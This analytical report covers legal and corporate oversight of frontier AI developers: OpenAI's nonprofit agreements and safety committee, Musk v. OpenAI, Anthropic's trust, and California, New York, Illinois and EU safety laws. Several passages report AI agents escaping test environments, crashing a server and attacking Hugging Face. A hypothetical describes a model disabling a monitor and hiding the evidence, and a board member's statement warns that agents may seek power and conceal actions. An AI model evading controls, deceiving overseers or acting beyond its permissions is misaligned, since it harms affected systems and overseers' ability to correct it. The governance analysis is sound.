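In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit gave money to causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Both states accepted a revised plan that October, after securing 20 commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's shares and a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

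The table sorts the main duties in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) by how easily someone could prove a breach.

| Duty | What would prove a breach | Concrete? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. | Someone else fills a seat. | Yes |
| The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker rights for itself. | The notice is late or missing. | Yes |
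| Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board. | The deadline passes without one. | Yes |
| The safety committee can halt a release, and its chair stays off the company's board. | The company releases a model after the committee has ordered a halt. | Yes |
| Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. | They refuse to meet. | Yes |
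| The company publishes a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. | No report appears. | The date is, but the contents aren't |
| Most of the company's directors are independent. | A director has a compromising interest, but the company's own board decides what counts as one. | Partly |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission. | Evidence shows that they also weighed profit. | No |
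| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others. | It stops trying altogether. | No |

California can take a dispute over its agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't change these promises on its own, as it can a roadmap. But the agreement sets no fine for a breach, and the public is not a party to it. If an attorney general loses interest, even the concrete duties may go unenforced.

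In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, whose reviewers are critics of the restructuring, rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the terms. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight. The reviewers had too little information on those eight, and mostly presumed compliance because they had seen no sign of a breach. Officials can ask OpenAI for more information at their meetings, but nothing about those meetings is public.

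OpenAI still had to appoint a second nonprofit-only director, and it seems to have met that requirement about seven weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. California's text refers to "at least one current" nonprofit director, which a strict reader might take to mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's version doesn't have this ambiguity.

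### How strong is the safety committee?

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can demand safeguards or halt a release even when a model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The company therefore can't defend a launch just by showing that it followed the framework.

The committee's power before a model's release is less clear. It oversees both development and deployment, but the strongest measure named in the agreement is halting a release. OpenAI could argue that the committee has no authority to stop a training run or withdraw a model from staff use, and the incidents of 2026 happened at those stages. A 2024 board document and a later contract set out the committee's authority in more detail, but OpenAI has published neither.

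When the states approved the restructuring, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is now some evidence that it has, but it is limited evidence unless we know which models were delayed and for how long.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) gives several reasons why the nonprofit might be reluctant to use its powers:

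- Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling themselves.
- The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which rewards speed.
- Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The last of these is the weakest. If removal requires two-thirds of all shares and the nonprofit votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it (66.7/74). New share issues would lower that figure, to about 78% if the nonprofit's stake fell to 15%, for example.

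A shortage of staff may matter more. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any employees of its own. At trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The nonprofit is not a research laboratory, but it is also responsible for overseeing the company's safety decisions, and it needs staff to do that.

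### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he joined the board and its safety committee because he thinks the danger from AI is close. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He calls these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

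He has two main reasons for worry. First, AI may soon be able to do all AI research, perhaps within months or perhaps only after several years. In the six months after that, the field might make more algorithmic progress than it had in almost a decade before. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show this danger is not just theoretical.

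Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He says joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. He wants the rest of the world to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

This is a good standard, and it applies to his own appointment. Outsiders can verify that OpenAI gave a seat to an expert who takes catastrophe seriously, but not what he achieves in private meetings. The committee could change that by publishing a short notice each time it delays a model, giving the date, what it asked for and what persuaded it to end the delay. The notice could leave out technical details that would help attackers.

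### Musk v. OpenAI

If the attorneys general don't act, someone else may try to enforce a nonprofit's mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He argued that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that its leaders had broken that charitable trust.

The court first had to decide whether a donor may bring such a case. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest" in a trust to sue as well, partly because leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical. In an order issued after a January 2026 hearing (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue as a donor, even though much of his money had passed through intermediary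 funds. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached those conditions.

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor of business law, had told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit. The ruling doesn't refute her, because having the right to sue is different from winning.

Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

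The deadline for suing makes it harder to enforce a mission that a company abandons gradually, because a donor may have too little evidence at the first small step but miss the deadline by waiting for a clear breach. OpenAI, which created a for-profit arm in 2019, argued that the period for suing had begun long ago. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until a 2023 investment removed the limits on profits, according to the Daily Journal.

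The ruling also helps very few people. A donor may be able to sue, but ordinary members of the public, whom the nonprofit exists to benefit, still can't. Donors may also have interests of their own. Musk, for example, runs a competing AI business. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes from the case that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of nonprofits.

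The lawsuit revealed facts that no voluntary report had. The court obtained private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman worried about telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to the nonprofit. If OpenAI became a for-profit three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". The public also learned of the safety committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

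Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so the attorneys general can't oversee it through their power over charities. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, and Anthropic says their arrangements are designed to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. It began with one of five board seats and was to gain more in stages until it had three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions.

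The trust controls who sits on the board, but this does not give it a veto over a model. If most directors want to launch one, the trustees' main recourse is to choose different directors. The trust exists to serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, so there is no ordinary beneficiary who could complain that the trustees had neglected their duties.

Anthropic's founders have a separate source of power. In August 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported plans for stock that would help insulate them from outside shareholders. The resulting structure, described in Fortune's October article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives a single share 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats. The seven co-founders hold that share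 through a company they own, and their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

This protects Anthropic's plan from investors who might want to abandon it for profit, but not from the founders, who wrote it. The trust is the check on the founders, so it matters a great deal how easily they could weaken the trust.

The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it. Before the share offering, changing the trust required either 75% of the founders' voting stock or 85% of all votes, according to Longterm Wiki. The offering may have changed those thresholds. If the founders' special share counted towards an 85% requirement, they would still need about 70% of everyone else's votes (34.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points). If a simple majority were enough, they could change the trust alone. If the 75% route still exists, they could also change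 it without outside investors, provided enough founders agreed.

### Writing safety promises into a corporate charter

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the legal document that creates it and sets out its basic rules. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a different document. Before OpenAI restructured, Dorff and Whitmer proposed that it write the priority of its mission into the new company's charter, along with more detail about what safe and beneficial AGI means. They argued that this would make the commitments public and durable because the charter is publicly filed.

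OpenAI's certificate of incorporation states the mission and requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. It does not include the 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally. But both attorneys general required the company to treat the OpenAI Charter, which contains the promise, as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and California's terms say the company will publish the Charter. The promise therefore remains on OpenAI's website, even though the company's April 2026 principles leave it out.

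One objection is that charters are hard to amend, while knowledge about AI changes quickly, which is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of them. Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times and was right to drop some of the old tests. But a charter may also be too easy to amend if the people who want to loosen it hold most of the votes.

The other objection is that broad promises are too vague for a court to enforce. A judge would struggle to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned", or what directors were thinking when they approved a launch. Even a clear breach might go unpunished, because shareholders may be the only people able to sue, and they may profit from the breach.

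A developer could meet much of both objections by putting procedures in its charter and leaving the technical standards in its safety framework. OpenAI's could read:

> The company will not release a model, or let staff use it outside sealed research systems, without the safety committee's written approval. The company may weaken its published safety framework only after 60 days' public notice and with the committee's written consent. The nonprofit may enforce this article in court, and nobody may amend it without the nonprofit's consent.

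A judge could check for a signed approval without knowing anything about AI. If the nonprofit refused to sue over a clear breach, an attorney general could ask whether its directors were neglecting their duty to the mission. The clause would show who had made each decision, but it would not guarantee good decisions, since a careless committee could approve everything.

### Internal audit

Directors also need to know what is happening inside the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends internal audit teams, which are common in other industries, especially finance. Employees on these teams check whether the company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

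Many companies divide risk management into three lines. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and sell models, which are responsible for the risks they create. The second would be safety and security specialists, who help those teams and challenge their decisions. The third would be internal audit, which checks how well the other two are working. The White House accord calls for an internal team and a board review, but a team that reports only to the chief executive would not be internal audit as Schuett defines it.

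OpenAI's security incidents in the summer of 2026 show why it matters whom an internal auditor reports to. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed the evaluations three days later. Its agents later attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain says the public does not know whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warnings. An internal auditor with access to incident records could have taken the warnings to Kolter without asking the managers whose decisions were in question.

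That might not have prevented the attack, because the auditor could have misjudged the warning too. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit depends on individuals' ability to spot bad practices, that it slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. He also cites studies linking internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but a link doesn't prove that the auditors caused the improvement. Catching fraud is also different from catching a deceptive model.

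Still, an internal audit team would cost little compared with training a model, and it would give a part-time committee staff to call on. The committee, not the chief executive, should set the team's budget and hire and, if necessary, dismiss its head. Employees could also bring concerns to the team, as Schuett suggests.

### A bad finding a week before launch

Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing its most important model of the year when its safety committee learns that the model switched off a monitor in a test and hid the evidence. Customers are waiting, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

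In an ordinary company, the committee usually has only the power the full board gives it. It can ask the board to delay the launch, and the board can order the chief executive to comply. If the directors prefer to launch, nobody can use the company's mission to stop them. In a public benefit corporation (PBC) without special arrangements, the directors must weigh the public benefit, but they may still decide to launch. A shareholder could sue, but would be unlikely to make much progress in a week and might lose money if the suit succeeded.

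At Anthropic, the chief executive or the board could stop the launch. Outside shareholders could not force it because they lack the votes. If the board approved the launch, the trustees could start replacing directors, but the model might be on sale before they finished. The founders could pressure the board, but their 50.1% would not let them elect the trust's directors.

OpenAI's committee has the strongest position because it can halt the launch itself. The company's directors aren't allowed to weigh the lost revenue against the committee's decision. If they released the model anyway, the nonprofit could remove them and the attorneys general could go to court. The nonprofit's board could try to get around the committee by reducing its authority, but it would have to give California advance notice of any material change. California's terms don't require notice if the board only replaces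 the committee's members. No one has to tell the attorneys general about the bad finding before Monday either, because the 21-day rule covers corporate changes, not launches.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026, when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference because of researchers' security concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The delay is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model at an awkward moment. But we can't infer from it what would happen if management wanted to launch and the committee disagreed, because Beaumont's report doesn't mention the committee.

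The outcome might then depend on what happens if the committee can't decide by Monday. California's agreement gives the committee both "an effective approval right" and the authority to halt a release. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval before every launch, indecision delays the model, but if the committee can only object, the model goes on sale in the meantime. OpenAI has not published the contract that should settle this.

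## Laws that bind developers to their published safety plans

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI therefore can't keep its framework secret the way it can with a contract between its nonprofit and its business. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a similar but stricter one.

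Laws of this kind turn a company's own promises into legal duties in five steps:

1. The statute lists subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover.
2. The developer decides what to promise on each subject.
3. The developer publishes the framework.
4. From then on, the developer breaks the law if it departs from the framework or misleads people about whether it is following it.
5. A public official can take the developer to court.

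Laws that bind developers to their published safety plans mainly settle two of the five questions about a plan: who judges whether the developer kept it, and what happens after a breach. In California, a breach leads to a civil penalty. These laws also loosely limit how the developer may change the plan.

A law can instead set the safety standard itself, as California's SB 1047 would have done. The bill would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under such a law, a court could find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had fully followed its plan. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can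 do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills then shifted toward transparency and away from liability.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing California's law, makes a good case for that shift. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad methods, while late ones leave people unprotected. Companies also hold much of the expertise. So the state trusts them to design their own precautions, makes them disclose their evidence, lets officials check it, and learns enough to write better laws later.

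The drawback is that two companies can do the same thing and only one of them breaks the law. For example, company A might promise to have an outside evaluator test every model before release, while company B promises outside testing "as appropriate". If both release similar models without outside testing, A has broken its framework and B probably hasn't, although the public faces the same risk from both.

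### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

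Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed computing threshold could miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If those totals include later training, most of SB 53's duties don't apply to those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

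A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must explain its approach to outside assessment, but the law's text does not require it to hire an assessor.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

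When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. It doesn't have to publish a report for a model it only uses internally, but it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

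SB 53's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This rule also covers statements outside official documents, so something an executive says in an interview could break it.

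Developers must review their frameworks once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, a company could weaken a threshold, release a model under the new version the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The statute sets no test for whether the justification is adequate. Still, a company that materially changes its framework and never explains why breaks the law, which was not the case before 2026.

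A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only four kinds of incident qualify, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

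It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, only the rule about deception could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether agents that escaped a test environment had deceived anyone.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The statute does not specify how to count violations, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as one. The statute itself does not give officials the power to halt a training run or a release. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the section on penalties mentions only large ones.

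Nobody routinely checks whether companies comply with SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

### What New York and Illinois add

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul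 signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a maximum of $3 million for later violations and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may matter more than the fines, because its staff will regularly monitor these companies.

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find a breach that no journalist or employee had noticed. But the audits start late, given that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

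AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a fair case for starting there, but legislators still need a way to find out whether the disclosures are true.

### Europe's mixture of rules and promises

The EU's AI Act sets a general standard and uses companies' frameworks to fill in the details. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regardless of what developers promised in their frameworks, they must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

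The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues note, while a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The Code prescribes much more of the framework's content than SB 53 does. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, have outside evaluators test their models unless an exception applies, and send the AI Office a report before they put a model on the market.

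A company that departs from its framework breaks SB 53 but does not automatically break the AI Act. It does, however, lose its easiest way to show that it has met the Act's duties, and the European Commission can then decide that it hasn't.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

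The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Their argument is serious because the exemption applies to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. If they are right, the Commission's new powers would not cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened. The Commission could answer that developers who signed the Code agreed to manage a model's risks throughout its life, including before release.

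| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| **Who gets the framework** | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| **Who decides what it promises** | The developer, on ten listed subjects | The developer | The developer | The developer, within the Code's criteria |
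| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Regular outside check** | None | A state oversight office | A yearly independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models |

### The first alleged breaches

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for hacking risk. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or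 hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

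OpenAI's position was awkward because it published its reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model, when it could have first amended the framework and given its reasons, as SB 53 allows. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's conclusion less convincing but doesn't disprove it, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had followed the rule, even if they accepted its reading. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

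The Midas Project's next complaint was much simpler. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four risks named in the European Code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra between June and September without including any tiers in their system cards, the documents in which it publishes its test results. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of companies under SB 53 that "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", and that they need only follow those rules.

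OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. This does not explain the missing tiers. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them but left them out, it has to show that the system cards still contained the summaries SB 53 requires. It might argue that it assessed the same dangers under other names. That is plausible for hacking, since it rated Astra Critical, but less plausible for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

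Even a clear win for the state would cost OpenAI little. If each of the three releases counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million. If each missing tier counts separately, there are twelve violations, one for each of four risks in each release, and the maximum is $12 million.

The state's lawsuit against OpenAI grew out of the hacking incidents instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The next day, Cheng reported that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (*Rob Bonta*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*,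 2026).

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

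The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state had a practical reason to use older laws, since it wants an injunction and an order to remove the danger, but SB 53 provides only for a penalty. SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies in place, so the state does not have to choose between them.

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported all, some or none of the 80 losses of control. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymized figures on incidents every year. These figures would be more useful if they included incidents that fell just outside the statutory definition, but companies don't have to report those.

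### Does punishing broken promises make them vaguer?

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own wording ambiguous. Critics of framework laws fear that companies will learn from this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The law punishes a company for breaking a promise, but not for declining to make one.
2. Officials can prove a breach of an exact promise more easily than a breach of a vague one.
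3. Companies want to avoid penalties.
4. Nothing else gives companies a strong enough reason to be exact.
5. So companies will write vaguer frameworks, and the law will discourage the very promises it was supposed to enforce.

For the most part, a Californian company can avoid penalties by promising less. It must address all ten subjects, but it can cover some of them in a sentence. It has less room to do this in Europe, because the Act's duties apply whatever its framework promises.

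The Midas Project's two complaints show how much easier exact promises are to enforce. Anyone can check a system card for a risk tier, whereas the earlier complaint depended on a disputed phrase and an ability that OpenAI could not measure. Vague promises still don't fully protect a company, because a court might adopt the stricter reading, and a vague assurance could mislead people enough to break the rule on false statements.

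The larger the fine for breaking a promise, the more companies gain by being vague. Suppose a company releases ten models a year and has a 10% chance of breaking an exact promise with each release. If the state would catch and penalize half of those breaches at $1 million each, the promise has an expected cost of 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $500,000 a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice. With a fine of $1.5 billion per breach, the expected cost would be $750 million a year, and the company's lawyers would want to remove the promise. Higher fines therefore make companies more careful to keep their promises but also more reluctant to make them. Even a small fine may make lawyers cautious, because an investigation brings bad publicity and demands for internal documents.

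Companies have reasons to be exact regardless of fines, since exact promises can attract customers and recruits, and staff need definite instructions. They also had reasons to be vague before these laws existed. Stelling and colleagues studied texts from before SB 53 took effect and found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause. This fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and a $1 million penalty seems too small to explain so large a change.

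A company can also make precise promises in a document that it doesn't treat as its legal framework. OpenAI has separate documents for its Preparedness Framework and its legal compliance, and Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation may not keep the promises outside SB 53, because the law defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A court could decide that the Preparedness Framework qualifies too, whatever OpenAI calls it. The rule on misleading statements would also apply to claims in either document.

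Supporters of framework laws can offer three remedies. The most direct is to set minimum content by specifying in law how exact a framework must be. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as a choice California still has to make. European experience is encouraging, since OpenAI's risk tiers, which follow the Code's categories, gave the Midas Project something definite to check under Californian law. The risk is that officials require the wrong test and companies keep using it after researchers have found a better one. A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring every threshold to have a named test, a result that triggers it, a safeguard and a person who decides, but letting the company choose each one.

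Audits help with detection but could encourage vaguer frameworks. If an auditor checks a company only against its own framework, the company with the vaguest framework will pass most easily, and better auditing would give companies more reason to promise little. Illinois could prevent this by having auditors list every commitment that was worded too vaguely to test. The company would then have to explain those commitments to customers and legislators.

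Comparing companies takes the least work, because their frameworks are already public. If one developer names its outside evaluator or sets a measurable limit, others will struggle to argue that doing so is impossible. SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks show how much companies could gain by copying one another. But comparison alone won't stop companies from all making their frameworks vaguer, and a company under pressure may care more about a lawsuit than a low score.

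The objection is a good reason not to rely on SB 53 as it stands, but it doesn't make voluntary pledges better, since companies can also make those vague and can break them without being fined. Setting minimum content for safety plans would address the problem most directly, and it becomes more important as fines grow.

### Would Congress check plans in advance?

Officials in the three states can act once a company has broken its framework, but none of the provisions described above makes a developer wait for approval. Members of Congress have put forward three bills that could change this, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bills, and Amodei's proposal of November 2026, differ in when anyone would check a developer's precautions:

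| Proposal | Check before training | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No approval requirement reported | The government could evaluate and block a model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | No approval requirement reported | The developer would need approval to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies could watch training, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | The government could block a dangerous model |
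| Amodei's outline | The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next | Developers would have to assess risks and admit outside testers |

An unclear plan can help a developer under SB 53 because it makes a breach harder for the state to prove. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would give developers a reason to be exact, since they might have to wait while officials asked what an unclear plan meant. But officials would need the expertise to judge the answers, and they might refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

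Amodei's waiting period is better timed than a check at release, because it would apply before a new model started building its successor. The SAFE AI Act could also cover training, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher.

### Roadmap promises outside the framework laws

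The table takes statements from OpenAI's roadmaps and asks whether SB 53 or the European rules would make the company keep to them.

| Statement | Do the framework laws cover it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth will get a personal AGI. | No |
| People will share widely in the economic gains. | No |
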